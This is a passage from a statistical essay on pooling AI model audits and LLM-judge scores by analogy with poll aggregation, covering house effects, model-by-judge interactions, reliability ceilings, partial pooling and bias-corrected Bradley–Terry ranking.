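The plain average falls by 2 points only because B published more of the polls in the second week. To remove the fall, the aggregator compares the two firms, sees that A is always 4 points higher, and assigns house effects of +2 to A and −2 to B. Subtracting each firm's house effect from its polls gives 50% for every poll.

If B were right and true support were 48%, the adjusted average would be just as steady but 2 points too high in both weeks. The adjustment makes the trend more reliable, but the level is accurate only if the two firms' errors cancel out.

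Real adjustments are less complete, because aggregators have to estimate house effects from noisy polls. In June 2026, the Democrats' published lead in FiftyPlusOne's average of House polls fell from 7 points to 5 in about two weeks. Morris (2026) explains in *Beware phantom poll swings (and how to spot them)* that rounding exaggerated the fall, which was from 6.7 to 5.5. Morris, who produces the average, thinks part of the fall was real, since individual firms such as YouGov also found the Democrats slipping. But much of it probably came from a run of new polls by Republican-leaning firms, even though the average already adjusts for house effects.

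### How current aggregators estimate house effects

Silver Bulletin first calculates an unadjusted average and measures how far each firm's polls are from it. It then adjusts the polls, recalculates the average and measures the house effects again, repeating the process until the results stop improving.

The adjustment removes only part of the estimated house effect for a firm with few interviews. If a firm's only poll is 3 points more Democratic than the average, much of the difference could be luck. For firms that poll very often, the adjustment approaches 100% of the estimated effect. In the average of House polls, those with partisan sponsors are initially assumed to lean about 1.7 points towards the sponsor's side, and the firm's actual record gradually replaces this assumption as evidence accumulates.

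Firms with better ratings have more influence on the average that defines a house effect of zero, which makes this a weighted version of the sum-to-zero constraint. The ratings depend partly on accuracy in past elections, so election results enter the calculation indirectly. But if the best-rated firms all make the same mistake this year, the adjustment will pull the other firms' results towards it.

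FiftyPlusOne compares each firm's polls with the average in every race the firm polls, then combines these comparisons across races. It also estimates a separate effect for each interview mode and moves partisan polls 1 point towards the sponsor's opponent.

The published estimates are mostly modest. In 2024, Silver Bulletin counted a Rasmussen poll with Trump ahead by 1 point as roughly a 2-point Harris lead (*Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?*), which implies a house effect of about 3 points on the margin. It made almost no adjustment to the New York Times/Siena poll. For 2020, *Estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020) reports effects from about 2 points towards Joe Biden to 3 points towards Trump, with most firms within 1 point and a lot of uncertainty about each. The 2020 figures are for a candidate's share of the vote, so the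 effects on the margin are twice as large.

### Errors that all the polls share

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The polls' root-mean-square error was about 3.5 points on the Republican share of the two-party vote, roughly twice what the usual margins of error imply.

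| | Typical error | Expected from sampling alone | Polls whose 95% interval contained the result | Average shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

The factor of two isn't a general rule. In a discussion of the study in *Survey Statistics* (2026), a reader pointed out that bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, so a very large but badly drawn sample could miss by many times its stated margin of error. Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agreed.

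The last column shows the average size of the error common to all polls in the same race, excluding differences between firms. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that firms struggle to reach the same kinds of people, use similar rules to decide who will vote and correct for missing respondents in similar ways. Unexpectedly high turnout among one group would then bias all their polls in the same direction. Undecided voters can have the same effect. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the increase in polling bias in 2016 to their number.

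Pooling can't remove a shared error. If every poll has the same error b, plus an independent error of typical size s, the typical error of an average of m polls is

√(b² + s²/m).

If the shared error b is 2 points and the error specific to each poll, s, is 3, one poll has a typical error of 3.6 points, the average of nine polls has 2.2, and the average of a hundred has 2.0. Adding polls reduces only the part that comes from s. Adjusting for house effects doesn't remove the shared error if the effects must sum to zero, because that constraint leaves out any error common to all the pollsters. The shared error cancels out in a comparison between two dates if it stays constant between them.

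Polls of the 2024 US presidential election had a clear shared error. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), an AAPOR task force report, examined 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the campaign. The polls missed the margin between the parties by 3.3 points on average and overstated the Democrats by an average of 2.7, so most of the error was in one direction.

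Polling error changes from one election to the next, so pollsters can't correct for it by subtracting the previous election's error. Polls overstated the Democrats by 3.1 points in 2016, 0.1 in 2018 and 4.6 in 2020, then overstated the Republicans by 0.6 in 2022. Applying the 2020 correction to the 2022 polls would have increased their error from 0.6 points to about 5.

### Herding

Firms herd when they move their results towards those of other firms, for example by choosing the weighting that gives the least surprising answer. Suppose true support is 50% and five firms find 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%. If each moves halfway to the average before publishing, the published results are 51%, 51.5%, 52%, 52.5% and 53%. The average is still 52%, 2 points too high, but the spread and the estimated house effects have halved, so the firms look more reliable and a reader has less reason to suspect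 an error.

Analysts look for herding by checking whether polls agree more closely than expected by chance. In an even race, the leads in polls of 1,000 people should have a standard deviation of about 3 points from sampling error alone. If a dozen such polls show leads within a point of each other, something has reduced the variation.

Polls may agree closely for reasons other than herding. Pasek and colleagues tested the 2024 swing-state polls, which agreed so closely that some observers suspected herding, and found no evidence of it. They think firms had adopted similar methods, such as weighting by party or by how people had voted in 2020.

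The task force tested this explanation by applying the same weighting to the raw data from more than 50 polls. Before weighting, the polls overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 8.6 points, and their errors had a standard deviation of 7.6. Weighting them all to the same demographics cut the standard deviation to 4.0 and the average overstatement to 5.5. Also weighting by 2020 vote, for polls that had recorded it, reduced the average error to 3.4 points and left the spread about the same. Standard weighting therefore made the polls agree much more closely, without any firm copying another, but left most of the shared error.

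## When an auditor's effect differs from model to model

Jackman's model gives each polling firm one house effect, which applies to all its polls. An auditor's effect can depend on the model being tested, for example because a classifier misses one model's refusals more often than another's. A formula for audits therefore needs an extra term:

score = overall mean + model + auditor + model-by-auditor interaction + question terms + noise.

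The model term is the gap between a model's average across all auditors and the overall mean. The auditor term is the house effect averaged over all models, and the interaction is the rest of the auditor's effect on each model. The question terms account for questions that raise every model's score and questions that affect some models more than others. Noise is the variation from run to run.

### What cancels when one auditor compares two models

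Suppose auditor a tests models X and Y. Leaving out questions and noise for the moment, the scores are

- for X, μ + m(X) + h(a) + g(X,a)
- for Y, μ + m(Y) + h(a) + g(Y,a),

where μ is the overall mean, m the model term, h the house effect and g the interaction. Subtracting the second from the first gives

m(X) − m(Y) + g(X,a) − g(Y,a).

The house effect h(a) is in both scores, so it cancels in the difference between them however large it is, but the interaction remains because its value differs from model to model. In the earlier example of auditors A and B, the interaction was large enough to reverse the order.

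If both models answer the same questions, the question effects they share also cancel. Question effects that differ between the models average out as the auditor adds more questions. The interaction between auditor and model doesn't average out, because the same auditor scores every question.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports a pilot in which replacing one judge with another raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. The gap between two versions of the prompts fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points, so the judge's effect mostly cancelled out. The pilot compared prompts rather than models, but the arithmetic is the same.

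### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963, a method from educational testing that divides the variance of scores among its sources instead of treating all error as one quantity. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a 1992 teaching module, explains it with an invented writing test in which raters grade students' essays on several topics.

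| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 |
| Topics | 0.06 |
| Raters | 0.02 |
| Student-by-topic interaction | 0.15 |
| Student-by-rater interaction | 0.04 |
| Topic-by-rater interaction | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The raters are about equally strict, but the order of the students depends heavily on the topic. Suppose each student writes on three topics and two raters grade every essay. Each error term shrinks with the number of topics, raters or both, so the error in comparing students is

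0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09.

Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between students. Here it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. It would be 1 if there were no error.

Topic difficulty and rater strictness don't matter for this comparison, since they affect all students equally. They do matter if students must reach a fixed pass mark, and the corresponding figure is then 0.68. Similarly, a buyer who wants the model that refuses least can ignore an auditor's house effect, but a buyer who requires a refusal rate below 5% can't.

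Doubling the number of topics raises the reliability to 0.82. The classical formula would predict 0.85 because it treats all error alike, but only adding raters reduces the student-by-rater term.

### The ceiling with one judge

The same calculation works for AI models, with questions in place of topics and judges in place of raters. With a single judge and more and more questions, every error term shrinks towards zero except the model-by-judge interaction. Reliability therefore can't exceed

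model variance / (model variance + model-by-judge variance).

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgments. The questions came from three public chatbot tests and a fourth set that Anand had selected because systems scored differently on them. On the public tests, the study covered 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine language models each rated the quality of the answers three times, from 0 to 5.

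| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges in the panel | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

Each figure is the ceiling for a single judge, and the size of the panel only determines which judges the estimate covers. The panel of nine included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. The six current models better represent what an auditor would use today.

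A common threshold for acceptable reliability is 0.8. On MT-Bench, Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach it with any number of questions, whereas five judges can with 30 questions. But the estimated ceiling for one judge, 0.798, has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be well below the threshold or well above it. The conclusion that extra questions eventually stop helping is therefore safer than any exact figure for the ceiling.

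The ceiling also depends on what the auditor is ranking. On MT-Bench, more than half of the variance between systems came from the prompt configuration. When Anand treated the model alone as the thing being measured, the ceiling with nine judges fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Most published rankings are of models, so the lower figure is arguably more relevant to them. With a single judge, two neighbouring models in the true top ten came out in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance.

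Better scoring instructions can raise the ceiling. With a panel of eight judges, replacing Anand's general instructions with MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from about 0.62 to 0.80.

Asking judges which of two answers is better raised the ceiling even more. When Anand had four judges compare each of 12 systems with a fixed opponent on 24 questions, the ceiling reached 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). The judges disagreed much less about which answer was better than about what score each answer deserved.

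However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied by system and reached 25 points for one, so it wouldn't cancel in a comparison between systems. The figure of 0.986 comes from running every comparison in both orders and averaging. Even then, the scores were imprecise, and one judge with 30 questions could reliably detect only win-rate gaps of about 19 points or more. The ceiling was high partly because the systems were far apart.

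High reliability doesn't make a ranking correct. On an older set of summaries with expert ratings, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges may share errors, as pollsters do.

### From judges to whole auditors

Anand's figures are for judges' scores of answer quality, not for refusals or political slant. The judges also all read the same answers, whereas auditors usually write their own questions and choose their own system prompts. The algebra holds for auditors if they are trying to measure the same thing, but applying it to them is an inference, and the size of the interaction has to be estimated from audits.

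Suppose the variance between models is 9 and the model-by-auditor variance is 6, which correspond to standard deviations of 3 and about 2.4 percentage points. With unlimited questions, one auditor's scores reach a maximum reliability of 9 / (9 + 6), or 0.60. Averaging three auditors' scores divides the model-by-auditor variance by three, which raises the maximum to 9 / (9 + 2), or about 0.82. If the effects are normally distributed, one auditor would put about 22% of model pairs in the wrong order, and three auditors together about 14%.

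Real audits also have error from questions and noise. The table assumes that this error adds a variance of 1,200 divided by the total number of questions, and that three auditors split the questions equally.

| Total questions | One auditor | Three auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Three auditors with 100 questions each do as well as one auditor with unlimited questions. More varied questions still help, especially in small audits, but they can't replace a second auditor.

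The ceiling also equals the expected correlation between the scores of two auditors who both ask unlimited questions. If the persuasion tests all measured the same quality, which they probably didn't, their corrected average correlation of 0.29 would imply a ceiling of only about 0.3 for one test.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) comes closer to an audit of behaviour. Three judges rated answers to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark as safe or unsafe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. But much of the judges' share may come from some judges being stricter overall, which cancels when one judge compares two models. The analysis doesn't separate out the model-by-judge interaction, so it can't set an upper limit on it.

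Messing estimates how much a harness's effect varies from model to model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks that 17 models took under six harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, so it covers much of what an auditor chooses. This model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Two equally capable models would therefore typically differ by about 5 points under any one harness (3.5 × √2), even with unlimited tasks. Four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models were separate by the leaderboard's own margins of error, but none remained clearly separate after Messing allowed for the harness.

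### CyclicJudge

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to use several judges. Five models each answered MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times and scored all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10.

The estimated variance in a model's score from judge to judge ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5.2 to 0.95 for Qwen 2.5 7B. If an auditor used one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge would account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's overall score.

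That figure overstates the threat to rankings because it combines the plain judge effect with the interaction. The average scores for all 25 combinations of model and judge allow a rough separation of the two. They give a variance of about 0.44 between models, 0.34 between judges and 0.33 for the interaction, which puts the ceiling for one judge at about 0.57, close to Anand's 0.600.

Some of this interaction comes from how widely each judge spreads its scores, which changes the gaps between models even if their order stays the same. Qwen gave the five models average scores between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them between 5.99 and 8.68. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, point out that one judge may use all of a five-point scale and another only three points. In this case the order changed as well,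 since Qwen tied itself for first place and the full panel ranked it last.

The CyclicJudge scheme shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in rotation. With five judges, 80 questions and one answer to each, every judge scores 16 of each model's answers. Every model gets the same mix of judges, and the auditor needs no more judgments than with a single judge. Without shuffling, one judge might score most of the mathematics and another most of the creative writing if the questions were in order of topic.

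Suppose an auditor can afford B judgments for each of n questions. Let v be the variance between a model's answers to the same question, j the variance between judges and e the remaining noise. Leaving out the variance between questions, which is the same for every scheme, the variance of a model's score is

- (v + j + e) / nB if a randomly chosen judge scores each new answer
- (5v + e) / nB if all five judges score each answer
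- (v + e) / nB if the judges rotate.

Using all five judges on each answer removes j, as rotation does, but the same budget then covers only a fifth as many answers.

Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their data and checked how often each scheme's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's.

| Scheme | 5 judgments per question | 50 judgments per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | 51% | about 50% |
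| Random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

Collecting ten times as many judgments from one judge made almost no difference, as the ceiling predicts. But the benefit of rotation depends on the test. On MindEval, which uses simulated therapy sessions, one judge chose a different winner 20% of the time, while the other three schemes never did with five judgments per session.

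Rotation recovers the ranking that these five judges produce, but another five might rank the models differently. With the variances calculated above, five judges would have a ceiling of about 0.87. That figure depends on including two much weaker models. The full panel gave the top three models 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61, and the same calculation for those three alone gives no measurable variance between models. An auditor could therefore reproduce the panel's winner almost every time without good evidence that it is the best of the three.

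### The design that identifies the interaction

To estimate the interaction, researchers need a fully crossed design, in which every auditor tests every model. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* what goes wrong without one. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers from those families, but no model judged its own answers. The Qwen judge looks strongly biased towards its own family, because it favoured Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time and other families' answers only 46.0%. The Yi judge looks fair, with rates of 49.7% for Yi and 50.1% for the rest.

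But the other judges also favoured Qwen's answers (54.4%) and disfavoured Yi's (42.1%). The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Across the four families, this preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. One judge's results can't reveal it, because they don't show how good the answers are.

Auditors can't correct for such favouritism by subtracting a standard amount. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking eight answers to medical questions placed their own 1.22 places higher on average than other judges did, but the effect varied substantially by judge. In *UXBench* (2026), a test of user experience, GPT-5.2 put GPT models at the top, while Claude Opus 4.7 underrated Claude models. Excluding judges that are also being ranked wouldn't solve the problem either. Anand found that self-preference explained at most 4.8% of the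 model-by-judge variance. Unequal classifier errors can produce the rest without any favouritism.

A crossed design also needs repeats. Suppose five auditors each give ten models one score, for a total of 50. The formula also has 50 independent terms, with one for the overall mean, nine for models, four for auditors and 36 for interactions. It will fit any set of scores perfectly, so nobody can tell whether an unusual score reflects an interaction or chance. If each auditor repeats the test with fresh questions of the same kind, an interaction should appear both times and chance differences usually won't. An auditor with plenty of questions can get the same information by splitting them into random halves.

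Each repeat has to be a new reply from the judge. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first stored their replies and returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats. Analysing those copies would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Zhang's experiment with judge prompts is fully crossed, but it has no repeats, so it can't show how much the scores would vary from run to run.

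Even a good design leaves a lot of uncertainty when there are few auditors. With ten models, three auditors and no other error, an estimated interaction variance of 6 would have a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 13. If the model variance is 9, the ceiling for one auditor could be from 0.41 to 0.72.

Published audits rarely share enough models for even a rough estimate. If two auditors, A and B, have no models in common, a gap between their scores could come from the models, the house effects or the interaction. If they share one model, X, the gap between its two scores is

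h(A) − h(B) + g(X,A) − g(X,B),

plus noise, so the house effects and the interaction remain mixed. With two shared models, the house effects cancel, but what remains is a single number that combines four interaction terms with noise.

Promptfoo, Anthropic, the Washington Post and Convovo have all run political tests, but only Promptfoo's and Anthropic's have any model versions in common, and they share just two. Even audits only weeks apart can cover different versions. The refusal test that Weidener and colleagues published in May 2026 included Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the Post's test in June used Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8.

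Messing recommends a small crossed pilot before a full evaluation, to find out where most of the variance lies. For auditors, this would mean agreeing on a few model versions, testing them all in the same period and publishing the results for each question.

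## Pooling results from several auditors

Published audits rarely cover the same set of models, so combining them produces a table with many gaps. Polling data has gaps too, because no firm polls every day, and Jackman's model fills them by linking each day's support to the next. AI models have no such natural order, so anyone combining audits has to link them through the models they share.

### Three auditors and three models

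Suppose auditors A, B and C each publish refusal rates for only two of three models, P, Q and R. The figures are hypothetical, and sampling error is negligible.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 20 | 30 | – |
| Auditor B | 45 | – | 50 |
| Auditor C | – | 35 | 30 |
| Raw average | 32.5 | 32.5 | 40 |

The raw averages put R first, with P and Q tied. But B reports much higher rates than the others, and B didn't test Q. Jackman's formula can separate the two influences if models take the place of days:

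score = model's refusal rate + auditor's house effect + error.

The house effect cancels when we compare two scores from the same auditor. A's scores put Q 10 points above P, and B's put R 5 points above P. If both are right, Q should be 5 points above R, which is what C found. The adjusted order is therefore Q, R, P.

Converting these gaps into refusal rates requires one more assumption, such as that the house effects sum to zero. The rates are then 30% for P, 40% for Q and 35% for R, and the house effects are −10 percentage points for A, +15 for B and −5 for C.

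The raw averages were misleading only because the table had gaps. If all three auditors had tested all three models, each model's average would have included the same three house effects, and the raw averages would have ranked the models in the same order as the formula.

Now suppose C had scored Q at 25 instead of 35. C's results then put Q 5 points below R, while A's and B's together still put it 5 points above. No set of refusal rates fits all the scores, so the formula looks for the closest fit. If Q is q points above P and R is r points above P, it minimises

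(q − 10)² + (r − 5)² + (q − r + 5)².

The minimum is where 2q − r = 5 and 2r − q = 10, which gives 8.3 for R and 6.7 for Q. R is now above Q, so a change in one score has reversed the pooled order.

Such a change could easily come from a model-by-auditor interaction, for example if C's classifier misses Q's indirect refusals. The formula has no term for interactions, so it spreads the 10-point inconsistency evenly over the table, and each of the six fitted scores differs from the published one by 1.7 points. These differences would be the same size if A or B had produced the odd result, so they don't show which auditor to question. Results from another auditor who tested all three models would help to show this.

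The simple formula works better when house effects are nearly the same for every model. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias about international political conflicts, one judge gave every model a higher bias score than the other did, but their scores still correlated at 0.97. Kendall's tau was 0.81, so the judges disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of models in ten.

### What the auditors need in common

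Shared models must connect all the auditors, either directly or through other auditors. If A tested only P and Q, and B tested only R and a fourth model, S, their results would not show how P and Q compare with R and S. One shared model would make these comparisons possible, but any interaction between that model and an auditor would distort all of them.

Researchers already pool tests of ability in this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the possible table. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models did little to link the tests. Their formula is

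score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Difficulty plays the part of the house effect, and the slope allows some benchmarks to spread models further apart than others. The fit also revealed interactions. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images.

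The S-shaped curve also keeps refusal rates between 0% and 100%. Adding a house effect of 15 percentage points to a model that refuses 95% of requests would give an impossible 110%. It is usually better to add the house effect to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to non-refusals. An effect that raises one model from 20% to 30% would then raise another from 80% to only about 87%.

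Auditors also have to test the same dated versions under the same settings. If a developer updates Q between A's test and C's, the formula will count the change in Q as a difference between the auditors. Listing the two versions as separate models avoids this mistake but may remove the only link between the audits.

Auditors who follow the same evaluation recipe may still test models on different questions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format and repository for evaluation results. It also reports reruns of 14 benchmarks on three models, compared question by question with the official records. On one benchmark, the rerun and the official records had no questions in common even though both followed the same recipe, which nobody could have detected from the overall scores alone.

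Most importantly, the auditors have to measure the same quantity. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two ways of measuring models' political lean in Switzerland. One was a voter questionnaire with 67 usable policy questions. The other gave models the official summaries of 48 real referendum proposals and told them to vote yes or no. The eight leading models mostly agreed more with left-wing than right-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the referendums most of them agreed best with centrist or centre-right parties.

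A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, though with only eight models the true value could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. The answer format may explain part of the difference, since the questionnaire had four options and the referendums had two. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, whichever side the proposals favoured. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. Pooling both sets of scores would produce a ranking, but it would be hard to say what that ranking measured.

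### Partial pooling

A model with results from only one auditor may have an extreme score because of an interaction or luck. Partial pooling deals with this by moving each model's estimate towards the average of all the models, and by moving it further when there is less evidence for it. In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = average + w × (model's own estimate − average),

where

w = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance of the model's estimate).

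This w is the same ratio as the reliability in generalizability theory. Suppose the average refusal rate is 30%, the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, and one audit has a typical error of 6 points for each model after the adjustment for house effects. If a single auditor puts a model at 45%, w is 36 / (36 + 36), or 0.5, and the pooled estimate is 37.5%. Another model averages 43% across four auditors with independent errors. Its error variance is only 9, so w is 0.8 and the pooled estimate is 40.4%. The second model now ranks higher because four auditors provide better evidence of an unusually high rate than one does.

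A hierarchical model does this for the whole table at once. It estimates each AI model's rate together with the spread of rates across models, and can treat house effects and interactions in the same way. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for such analyses and recommends it for small evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 results.

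*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with alternatives. When used to estimate how much reasoning affects performance, the hierarchical model was a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as a method that resamples whole groups of results. NIST found that a related type of model gave similar scores to simpler methods and estimated the scores' uncertainty more efficiently. That model also relied on more assumptions, some of which analysts could check.

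Partial pooling depends heavily on the assumption that the models belong to the same group. Gab's Arya comes from a right-wing social network, so there is little reason to expect it to resemble mainstream chatbots. If there are few results for Arya, partial pooling would still pull its estimate towards theirs and make it look more ordinary than it is. Auditors should therefore also publish the unpooled estimates.

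### The probability of each rank

A numbered list doesn't show how uncertain the order is. Analysts can instead publish the probability that each AI model holds each rank. To estimate these probabilities, they use the hierarchical model to draw thousands of sets of plausible refusal rates, rank the AI models in each set and count how often each comes first, second and so on.

In the second version of the example, where C's score for Q is 25, the misses suggest a typical error of about 4 points per score. This estimate is very rough because it comes from a single inconsistency. If it is right and the errors are normally distributed, R has about a 63% chance of refusing most often, Q about 35% and P about 1%. These probabilities are more informative than ranking R first and Q second, because they show that P is very probably last and that the order of R and Q is close to a guess.

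In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, and ranked 173 models on each set to estimate how likely each model was to come first. The two leaders, which had tied at 79.2% on the benchmark, came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, while the third-placed model came first in 26.4%. The leaders' score was probably also about 0.9 points too high, because a model is more likely to rank first when luck has raised its score.

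Each draw contained only 268 tasks, so the method may make the order look somewhat less stable than it is with all 500. But the method covers only uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A pooled ranking also has to allow for interactions between models and auditors, which would make first place even less certain.

### Averaging ranks

A much simpler method is to average each model's position in the published rankings. This removes house effects that shift every model's score equally, without estimating them, and the auditors don't need a common scale. Like a rank correlation, it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

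In the example with P, Q and R, averaging ranks happens to give the same order as the formula, both before and after the change to C's score. But the method can give badly wrong results when auditors test different models. Suppose another auditor tests only S and T, which rarely refuse, and measures refusal rates of 3% for S and 1% for T. S ranks first in its only ranking, so its average rank is 1. Q's average rank is also 1 in the first version of the example, so the method treats S and Q as equally cautious.

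If every auditor tests every model, averaging ranks is harder to manipulate than averaging scores. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring it to the top of a leaderboard. They compared average scores with mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. If there are no ties, mean win rate puts models in the same order as averaging ranks.

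| | Average score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 subjects | 44.5 subjects |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 tasks | 22 tasks |

The figures are medians across the models. They probably differ because a very large gain on one test can make up for small deficits on many others when a leaderboard averages scores. The calculation assumes that training on one test doesn't improve results on the rest. If it does, a developer would need fewer tests than the table shows.

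### Rozado's combined ranking

In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado combined four measures of political lean into a ranking of 20 chat models:

- whether the model's wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
- whether its policy recommendations leaned left or right
- whether it wrote more positively about left-wing or right-wing public figures
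- how it scored on three political orientation tests.

Rozado converted each of the four measures to standard scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then averaged them with equal weight. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked least biased, followed by xAI's Grok. Two other Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, ranked most biased. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked 17th.

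Standard scores give every measure the same mean and spread, and the table had no missing values to distort the average. But if the models barely differ on one measure, chance differences on it will count as much as real differences on another. A standard score of zero also marks the average model rather than a neutral one, so Rozado's finding that most chat models lean left comes from the separate measures, not the combined score.

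The four measures are less independent than they seem. The first used the same policy recommendations as the second and the same comments on public figures as the third, so an unusual set of answers could affect two measures. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the answers for the second and third. All four came from one researcher, so the ranking can't show how much another auditor's results would differ. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

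The combined score is a reasonable summary for a reader who cares equally about all four measures. It is less useful for estimating a single underlying lean, especially given results like Barmettler's.

### The judge-corrected Bradley–Terry model

Some auditors don't score answers one by one but ask a judge which of two is better. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and assumes that

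probability that X beats Y = σ(θ for X − θ for Y),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, added terms for the judge's habits. Their judge-corrected version is

probability that X beats Y = σ(θ for X − θ for Y + position effect + judge's affinity for X − judge's affinity for Y).

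The position effect is the advantage of being shown first, and affinity is a judge's preference for particular models, such as those from its own developer. The analysis also included answer length and allowed the position effect to vary between judges. A joint analysis combined the comparisons with ordinary scores, using a term for how strict each judge is, which is a house effect. Affinity is a model-by-judge interaction.

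They applied it to MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. For two equally good answers, their estimates imply that

- the answer shown first wins about 46% of the time
- an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins about 54% of the time
- an answer from GPT-4's own family wins about 60% of the time against one from another family.

The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so about one pair of models in ten changed places.

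It is unclear how many of these changes were improvements. The paper gives no margin of error for affinity, and GPT-4's results alone can't separate favouritism from better answers. The paper also reports that models from the judge's family moved up most after the correction, although removing favouritism should by itself move them down. The printed interval for the position effect, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because −0.253 to −0.076 would be centred on the estimate of −0.165.

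In simulations with 30 models and a known true order, the corrected version usually recovered that order from fewer comparisons than win rates or average scores did. This supports the method when judges' biases have the form assumed in the formula.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that gives more influence to judges who reliably separate strong models from weak ones. It multiplies the difference in strength between two models by a number that is higher for these judges. The resulting rankings agreed better with human preferences than unweighted ones did. However, the number measures how sharply a judge follows the pooled ranking, not whether that ranking is correct, so a judge who avoids a mistake that most others share could lose influence.

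A hierarchical model is the best of these options for refusal rates from auditors who test overlapping sets of AI models, because it can handle missing entries in the table, include interactions and show the uncertainty. The judge-corrected Bradley–Terry model suits paired comparisons if judges from several developers take part. Averaging ranks is a useful check when the table is complete.

### A proposal for swapping prompts and classifiers

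Pooling shows how much auditors differ but not which of their choices cause the differences. Auditors could find out by exchanging parts of their tests, as proposed below, though no group appears to have done this in full.

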